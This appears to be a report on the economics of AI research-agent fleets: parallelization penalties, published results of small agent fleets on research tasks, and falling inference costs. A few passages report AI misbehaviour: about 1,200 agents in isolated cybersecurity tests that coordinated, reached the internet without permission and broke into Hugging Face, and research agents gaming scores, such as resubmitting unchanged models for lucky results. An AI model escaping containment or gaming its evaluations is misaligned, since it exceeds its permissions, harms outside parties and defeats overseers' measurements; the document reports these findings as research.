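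| Fleet | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents | 8 | 32 | 251 |
| 10,000 agents | 16 | 100 | 1,585 |
| 1 million agents | 63 | 1,000 | 63,000 |
| Gain from 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0× | 3.2× | 6.3× |
| Gain from 1,000 to 1 million | 8× | 32× | 251× |

Most of the values used for λ are assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from an estimate for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015 that sets λ to 1, then changes λ to 0.75. A second parameter, β, measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. Over the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. β is 3.1 with λ = 1 and 2.4 with λ = 0.75. The ratios are 0.32 and 0.31, so both versions fit the historical record about equally well. If research gets less productive per person while the number of researchers grows, the growth rates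 alone can't show whether researchers are duplicating work or ideas are getting harder to find.

In the best-known study of research productivity, Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing total spending on research and development by a scientist's wage, as the OECD explains. That spending includes equipment as well as salaries, so adding agents without adding chips for experiments should add less than an exponent based on this count implies.

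AI forecasters have mostly chosen lower values. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests an AI takeoff model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years with the model's best-guess settings and by two years with its aggressive ones. In online discussions, forecasters have also suggested values of about 0.4 to 0.55.

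One estimate implies no penalty. Chan and colleagues average results for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40, which would mean that twice the researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Taken literally, a million agents would progress 16,000 times as fast as a thousand. The results come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize. They measured research labor by counting the people who published papers in each area. Compute grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

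A single exponent is probably wrong for very large fleets. At λ = 0.3, a thousand researchers would be only eight times as fast as one, which seems too pessimistic. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rapidly growing fleet might divide up the easy work first. In that case, λ would fall as the fleet grew. If λ were 0.8 up to a thousand agents and 0.4 beyond that, a thousand agents would be 251 times as fast as one, and a million would be only 16 times as fast as a thousand.

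### Trammell's limit on working in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the standard formula must be wrong to imply that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once.

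Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide work, carry it out at the same time, coordinate it and put the results back together. In the simplest version of his argument,

effective research input = min(*R*, *P*)

where *R* is the research input available and *P* is the most that current tools can use at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, raise *P*. Trammell thinks that *P* has usually grown fast enough in the past, so that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by making *R* grow much faster than before.

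The outcome depends on how quickly *P* improves. If *P* keeps up with *R*, AI progress can accelerate as the standard models predict. If *P* grows more slowly than *R* but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later and less sharply. If *P* grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

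Better tools for running agents in parallel would mainly help actors with large fleets. If current tools can use at most 10,000 agents on one project, a fleet of a million is only ten times as effective as a fleet of a thousand, because the other 990,000 agents have nothing useful to do. Raising the limit to a million would make the larger fleet a thousand times as effective as the smaller one. The smaller fleet would gain nothing, because it was already below the limit. Tools that only prevent duplicated work would help both fleets.

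Nobody has a good estimate of *P*. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show where additional agents start to repeat one another's work. Fixing the time also helps separate the parallelization penalty from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that historical data can't separate.

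### What copies can do that people can't

The values economists use come from human research, and agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new human employee needs months to learn a project, but a new agent can start with the same weights and text as the agent it joins. Operators can also copy an agent mid-task. For example, they can turn one agent that has spent an hour reading a code repository into ten that each try a different fix without rereading it. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, although he still thinks there would be a limit.

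Agents can also pass on what they learn. *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Trammell's argument that if machines learn from one another's experience, automating two jobs will have more than twice the impact of automating one. In research, an agent that finds out why a training run crashed could save every other agent the same search.

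However, sharing has to be selective. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that work independently, agents that share their experience, and agents that share it and also have specialized roles. In one set of tasks, agents had to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agents with both sharing and roles produced the fastest code in all seven comparisons. Their code took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than the independent agents' code, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than the code from agents that only shared. Since the second maximum is larger, agents that only shared did worse than independent agents in at least one case, and this may be because they settled on the same approach too early.

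Large numbers of agents can coordinate without being asked. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that a thousand copies can exchange information and pursue a common plan, but not that each copy would contribute different ideas.

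The lack of variety seems harder to fix than the lack of communication. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects fine-tuning and continued learning will eventually let developers make AI teams more varied than human ones. Users of open-weight models can already try this by fine-tuning several versions of a model or mixing models from different companies.

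### Faster agents or more agents

An actor can also make its agents faster. If every agent thinks twice as fast and the experiments keep up, the whole project takes half as long. The parallelization penalty doesn't apply, because nobody has to divide the work any further. With *s* for the speed of each agent,

pace of progress ∝ *s* × *N*^λ

Dean's hypothetical chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350, and which fleet makes faster research progress depends on λ. At λ = 0.8, the larger fleet progresses 4.3 times as fast as the smaller one. The smaller fleet progresses 1.4 times as fast as the larger one at λ = 0.5, and 4.8 times as fast at λ = 0.3. They progress equally fast at λ = 0.56, near the middle of the range that forecasters use.

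Buying more chips of the same kind mostly lets more agents run at once rather than making each one faster. An agent with a GB200 rack to itself generates text only about a fifth faster than one that shares the rack with 999 others. Higher speeds require chips with more memory bandwidth and faster links between them, or methods such as speculative decoding. Spreading one model over more chips also helps, until the added communication between chips cancels out the time saved.

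With more chips, an actor can do more training runs at once, but each run still includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell says that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten that sequence. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and even an agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person has to wait for a successful run to end.

Future gains may come mostly from running more copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. At λ = 0.5, the extra copies would speed up research about 32-fold and the faster thinking fourfold, for a combined speedup of about 126-fold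 before counting the gain in capability.

### A thousand agents against a million

A strong parallelization penalty reduces the disadvantage of small actors. Suppose two actors run the same model at the same speed and have experiment compute in proportion to their number of agents. Work that takes a million agents one month would take a thousand agents eight months at λ = 0.3, two years and eight months at λ = 0.5, 21 years at λ = 0.8, and 83 years with no penalty (λ = 1).

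Open weights make this comparison more favorable to the smaller actor because both sides can run agents of the same quality. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A thousand copies of a brilliant model could therefore achieve more than a million copies of a mediocre one, whatever the value of λ.

However, the owner of the million agents doesn't have to put them all on one problem. They could work as a thousand separate teams on unrelated problems and get a thousand times as much done as one team would. The owner could also run fewer agents at higher speed, let each one reason for longer, or use the chips for experiments too large for the smaller actor to run. The formula describes the gain from adding copies to a shared goal, so it probably understates what a large actor can do with its chips.

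The smaller actor gains most where trying several approaches takes little compute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. If each approach has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, ten approaches give a 40% chance that at least one works and a hundred give 99.4%, so a thousand would add almost nothing. But if all the agents share a blind spot, their failures aren't independent, and a hundred copies of one model may have little more chance of success than ten. A group with a few hundred agents might do better to divide them among Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Ergo than to run only the best of the three.

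## What small fleets of research agents have achieved

Groups of one to a dozen agents have beaten human researchers on problems where a program can score each attempt, at costs from a few hundred dollars to a few tens of thousands. They have done badly on research questions where someone has to judge the answer. Almost all of these agents ran on closed models, but one large test included an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which did well.

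### Problems that a program can score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had one coding agent improve the program that trains a small language model. In each experiment, the agent changed the training code, trained the model for a few minutes and measured how well it predicted new text. It kept the change if the score improved and otherwise restored the old code. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* gives a pace of about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU. At that pace, the 700 experiments took 58 GPU-hours, or less than $300 at $5 an hour. The only human comparison is with Karpathy's own starting code, and some of the gain may come from tuning he hadn't bothered to do.

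In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the harder problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including chips. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached only 0.23.

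*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Anthropic's next experiment, which covered ten common faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that reduces it. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one H200. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents did not know about.

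The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them cost at most $960 per fault. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault, which took about 75 H200-hours of training plus scoring time. A university with one server of eight H200s could therefore repeat the experiment, and Anthropic has published the software for it.

### How fair the human comparisons are

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods of their own. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting chips.

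However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The comparison is also between the best of about 150 methods and the best of about four. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 150 will be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods in numbers people can't match, rather than as a direct comparison.

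The methods may also have made the models worse at other things. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The two researchers in the earlier experiment could revise their work, but they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days and also cost $150 an hour, their time was worth $16,800. The agents cost slightly more and got a much better result.

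Agents also try to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the weak-to-strong task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the main experiment. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

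In both experiments, the agents' methods lacked variety, as expected from copies of one model. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Wen and colleagues got faster progress and a higher final score by starting each of the nine agents in a different direction. Chen and colleagues tried the same with five human-written ideas and saw no benefit, perhaps because their agents had already read a shared survey of the literature. When they removed the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of sycophancy the agents eliminated fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so this could be due to chance.

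### Two agents and forty chips

The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality with as little training as possible. In one version, contestants try to use the fewest training steps (updates to the model's weights) and may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The computing company Prime Intellect entered two coding agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and lowered the record from the 2,990 steps set by people to 2,930.

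The runs took about 14,000 H200-hours, so the two agents kept an average of 42 chips busy around the clock. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 2% reduction in steps cost $42,000 to find. Whether the search is worth that much depends on how much training an organization does. If the saving carried over to large models, a company that spends $500 million on final training runs would save $10 million. A laboratory that spends $1 million would save $20,000, less than half of what the search cost. Small organizations do better to use what others publish than to do this kind of research themselves.

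### Open and closed models on the same task

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect later used the contest to compare 18 models in 153 runs. Each run had eight H200s for up to eight days, or about 1,500 chip-hours. These chips were for the experiments, and the closed models ran elsewhere.

The starting program needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry claims 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists how much of this gap each model closed in its best run:

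| Model | Weights | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |

Kimi K3 finished far behind Fable 5, close to Opus 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It took longer than Opus 5 to reach its result, and was 80 steps behind it after the first day. The ranking is rough because it uses only each model's best run and the runs differed in length. The software around the model also matters. K3 closed 45.8% of the gap when it used Moonshot's own coding tool instead of Prime Intellect's.

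Moonshot's own figures for PostTrain Bench are similar, with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring about four fifths as high as Fable 5.1. An open-weight model can therefore already do this kind of research about as well as most closed models, though not as well as the best one.

None of the agents matched the best human entry. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the results, reports that the leading models mostly found known optimizer techniques. Finding these is still useful to a small laboratory, which may not have an expert who knows them all.

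### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no program can score. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether a model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could start helper agents and had six days for each question, $3,000 for tokens and a separate GPU budget. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results like conference submissions.

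The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human organizers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable text. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues had expected an agent to get stuck on errors.

Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, after a few detectors failed, the agent concluded that no detector based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

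A bigger budget probably wouldn't have fixed these papers. Each agent spent less than half of its token budget, and one first declared its project finished with hours left. The exception was a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Running out of money partly explains why its experiments were too small, but Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same mistakes as before.

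An actor with a large fleet could instead have agents write a thousand papers and keep the best. But it would need a reliable way to find the best one, and the evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. In these projects, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but one outside reviewing tool recommended early drafts for acceptance. Both papers were bad, so these projects don't show whether AI reviewers would recognize a good one. Even when the reviews were sound, the agents didn't change course, and they answered fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

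Other agents have had papers accepted. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, which wrote three papers for a 2025 conference workshop. One of them scored above the acceptance threshold. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and developers don't have to disclose how many attempts failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Some of the organizers are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The organizers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5 still came first in the speedrun. A developer can restrict what outsiders do with a closed model while using the full version itself, but it can't impose such restrictions on open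 weights after releasing them.

On this evidence, a small fleet is useful for improving training code, optimizers and fine-tuning methods if people choose the goal and build a test that is hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main limit on alignment research. Whether small fleets would be enough for fast AI progress depends on how much of the work at the leading companies is raising scores on known metrics, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

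### What the companies measure themselves

The leading companies report larger effects, but their tests of research ability use little hardware. Prime Intellect notes that in Anthropic's internal test, a model speeds up a small training program on a machine without GPUs, and that OpenAI has used a version of the speedrun that runs on one H100 for less than a day. A good score on either test shows that a model can optimize code, which small fleets have already done in public.

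Anthropic's 26% figure for August 2026 comes from its R&D Automation Index, which doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. According to Chan and colleagues, that figure had grown 26-fold since March, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's progress sped up by anything like that factor. METR estimates only about a doubling. Much of the newly automated work may not have been holding the company back.

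In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety report on the models doesn't mention this. In September, when OpenAI described its progress toward an automated research intern, it did disclose how often its agents still needed human help.

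All of these figures are self-reported by companies with hundreds of thousands of chips and thousands of experienced staff. They can't show what a hundred agents would achieve at a university, where the agents could run fewer experiments and would have fewer experts to correct them.

### From small models to large ones

A small fleet usually has to experiment on small models, so its results matter to the leading companies only if they also hold for large models. The evidence so far is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals. But even a model 4.7 times the size of the largest original would have only about 33 billion parameters, around 1% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

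Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, on Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they didn't get good enough signals from the larger model, which might be fixable. They also observe that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

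Agents can avoid this problem by working on the large model directly. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve spend a week on one with 72 billion. Each group reduced all ten faults together. At $4 an hour per agent, twelve agents cost about $8,000 a week, not counting the chips used for training.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on a behavioral test to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison favors the agent, because it was optimizing for that test, while Anthropic's training has to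 cover much more. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training.

Two GB200 racks are enough for full fine-tuning of K3.1 Pro. Because the weights are open, an actor with that hardware could have agents improve the large model directly, rather than develop a method on a small model and hope it carries over.

Pre-training research can't avoid the problem in this way, but ideas from very small models sometimes carry over to large ones. People working on the nanoGPT speedrun developed an optimizer called Muon, which Z.ai and Moonshot later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. There is less evidence so far that the agents' own discoveries carry over. Karpathy's larger model was still small, and the model in Prime Intellect's comparison has 124 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro.

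## How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

According to most recent estimates, the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. A fleet that only a large company can afford when a model comes out may therefore be affordable for a university two years later. Organizations that run open-weight models on their own chips probably gain less, because part of the decline comes from sellers cutting their profit margins.

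### Better chips, better software, smaller models and competition

New chips do more work per dollar, an improvement that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts at about 1.3-fold a year. That figure may be too low for agents, because memory often limits how many of them a chip can run. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 does the agent work of eight H200s. If a GB300 costs twice as much as an H200, one new generation of chips cuts the chip spending per agent to a quarter. But memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, so expensive memory could slow these savings.

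Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips. Operators use speculative decoding, KV-cache compression, and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the earlier text. Anyone can measure the gain by running the same model on the same chips with old and new software.

Small new models also match large old ones, often thanks to distillation. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the cheapest current models match the flagships of one quarter earlier on most tests of agentic and professional work. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. If developers cut parameters and data by the same factor, the model gets about 1.6 times smaller each year.

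Newer models may also need fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

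Competition can lower the price of tokens even when the cost of producing them stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported in September that companies were starting to price tokens like a commodity and that some AI developers had been forced to make cuts. *The Price of Progress* separates this effect from technical progress by looking at open-weight models. Since anyone can host them, no host can charge much more than its costs for long. Dividing the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in chips gives the contribution of better algorithms, about threefold a year.

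On GPQA Diamond, algorithmic progress makes a given score an estimated 3.2 times cheaper each year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate combines the effects of serving software, smaller models and shorter reasoning. If smaller models account for a factor of 1.6, the other two together account for about 2, although this split is only a rough guess. Better chips add a factor of 1.3, so chips and algorithms together make a given score about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Across open and closed models, the lowest price for a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for competition.

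### The cheapest way to reach a score

The largest recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached a given score at each point in time. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

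*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of about 725 in less than 18 months, from $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model at the end of January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This is an extreme example. The average decline was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and seven- to tenfold for games.

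The pace also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. *The Price of Progress* shows a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

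*The Price of Progress* multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025, and the largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. A regression estimates how fast the price falls at a constant score. The five- to tenfold result applies to models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Across all models, the decline is almost half as fast, perhaps because many developers care more about speed or about abilities that these benchmarks don't test.

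An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The analysis did not account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In February 2026, Epoch called it less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

### An index for the whole market

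Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much smaller decline. He collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate their capability. The price per token for a model of constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give central estimates between 29% and 59%.

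Zhu's index covers every model on sale, while Emberson and Roodman track only the cheapest way to reach a given score. The index also measures the price of tokens rather than the price of finished work. If a buyer switches to a model that charges the same price per token but needs a tenth as many tokens, the buyer saves 90%, but the index shows no decline.

The measured decline also depends on which months are included. All of the decline in Zhu's central estimate happened in 2025, about half of it in February and September, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in his price data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu left out August because its prices came from a different source, which made the index drop artificially.

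In November 2026 Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had applied it to all earlier months. These data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's report, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Decline per year |
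|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier analysis | Tokens of models above a set score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A full benchmark run on the cheapest models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens of all models, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

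The estimates by Emberson and Roodman and by *The Price of Progress* are the most useful to a fleet's owner, because the owner can choose the cheapest suitable model and has to pay for every token it writes. For research agents, fivefold seems a safer figure than 13-fold, because the benchmarks behind both estimates consist mostly of problems with known answers, and developers can train small models to do well on them.

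*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about electronic circuits, supports this caution. It found that the cost of reaching a given total score had fallen sharply, because cheaper models could now reach it, but a typical correct answer had become only a quarter cheaper, from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. For any one question, the cost of a correct answer had risen, because answers got longer faster than tokens got cheaper. The hardest questions also remain expensive. A score of about 95% cost $8 for the whole test, and the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20.

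### Does the cost burden persist?

Ord and Epoch AI disagreed in February 2026 about how long the high cost of inference will last. Ord had argued in a post that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, mostly helps models make use of longer chains of thought. His main evidence was a chart that OpenAI published with o1. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. They would therefore rely on inference, and users would pay for it on every task.

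Epoch AI agreed that inference often gives the better return and that a model's newest abilities tend to need long outputs. But it expected the cost of each ability to fall quickly after that. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it, the same job could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch also doubted the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its compute axes, and a newer training method produced more than twice the improvement of an older one for the same increase in compute, though in much smaller experiments.

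Much of the disagreement arises because Ord and Epoch are looking at different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of the best results available at any time, and Epoch with the cost of results that somebody has already achieved. The models in Ord's study of agent costs were all among the best when they came out, so the study can't measure how fast an older ability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of a fixed score falls, but the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rises three- to 18-fold a year because they are larger and reason for longer. If last year's best result cost $100, the same result might cost $20 today, while this year's best would cost $300 or more.

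Epoch's later estimate that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold a year strengthens its case that inference costs burden any given task only temporarily. Ord is probably right that the burden persists for anyone who always wants the best model. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the leading models' progress coincided with higher spending on inference.

### A fleet that costs $100 million a year

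A thousand agents could cost $100 million a year if the first open-weight model able to do automated research needs as much hardware per agent as today's leading closed models seem to. The cost of the same fleet, at the same level of ability, would then fall as follows:

| Decline per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (better algorithms only) | $31 million | $10 million |
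| 5-fold | $20 million | $4 million |
| 13-fold | $7.7 million | $0.6 million |

At $100 million, large technology companies, the best-funded start-ups and states that make it a national priority can afford the fleet. At $20 million, a mid-sized technology company or a national laboratory could pay for it. At $4 million to $8 million, so could start-ups with ordinary venture funding and university institutes with a large grant. At $0.6 million, a single research group could run the fleet for about the cost of a few researchers.

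At the fivefold rate, the bill would be $4 million after two years. That is plausible, since a thousand agents with long contexts would cost the same today on Kimi K2.6. At Zhu's 1.7-fold rate, the bill would still be $36 million, which few universities could pay. But his index doesn't follow the cheapest models, so his rate is probably too low here.

An actor that already owns its chips doesn't benefit when newer chips get cheaper or hosting companies cut their margins, so the first row of the table applies to it. After a year, better algorithms still let it run the same number of agents on 31% of its chips, or 3.2 times as many on all of them.

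The owner gets these savings only by replacing the model with newer ones of equal ability. Zhu found that the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, so almost all of the decline he measured came from new models. At that rate, the $100 million fleet would still cost about $87 million after two years. Holders of the original weights could improve the serving software and distill a smaller model themselves, but this takes skill and compute. If developers released one model able to do automated research and then stopped publishing weights, the cost of running it would probably fall more slowly than the benchmark estimates suggest.

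A shortage of chips to rent can also stop token prices from falling. Efficiency may continue to improve during the shortage, but chip owners keep more of the benefit.

### Costs that fall more slowly

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objects that open-ended work also takes retries, checks and a person who approves the result. If half of all tasks need 15 minutes of human help, a thousand agents that each finish one task a day need 125 hours of skilled human help a day. At $300 an hour, this costs nearly $14 million over 365 days. An agent that gets cheaper without getting more capable needs as much help as before, so the cost of supervision stays the same.

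Experiments also get cheaper more slowly than agents. A faster or smaller research agent doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a test model of a given size. If the size of the tests stays the same, their cost falls mainly with the price of chips, or about 1.3-fold a year. An actor that spends $100 million on agents, $100 million on experiments and $14 million on supervision would have these costs two years later:

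| Yearly cost | At the start | After two years, agents 5× cheaper a year | After two years, agents 13× cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | $100 million | $4 million | $0.6 million |
| Experiments | $100 million | $59 million | $59 million |
| Supervision | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| Total | $214 million | $77 million | $74 million |

The total falls by a factor of less than three, and the result is nearly the same at either rate. Falling inference prices therefore help most with research that needs few training runs, such as writing faster code or finding better ways to organize agents. Start-ups and universities could soon afford a thousand agents for this work. Research on new model designs would remain limited to organizations that can pay for the experiments.

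### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling prices make it easier for a small actor to reach an absolute threshold, such as running a thousand agents able to do useful research, but they don't help it catch up with leaders who benefit from the same decline.

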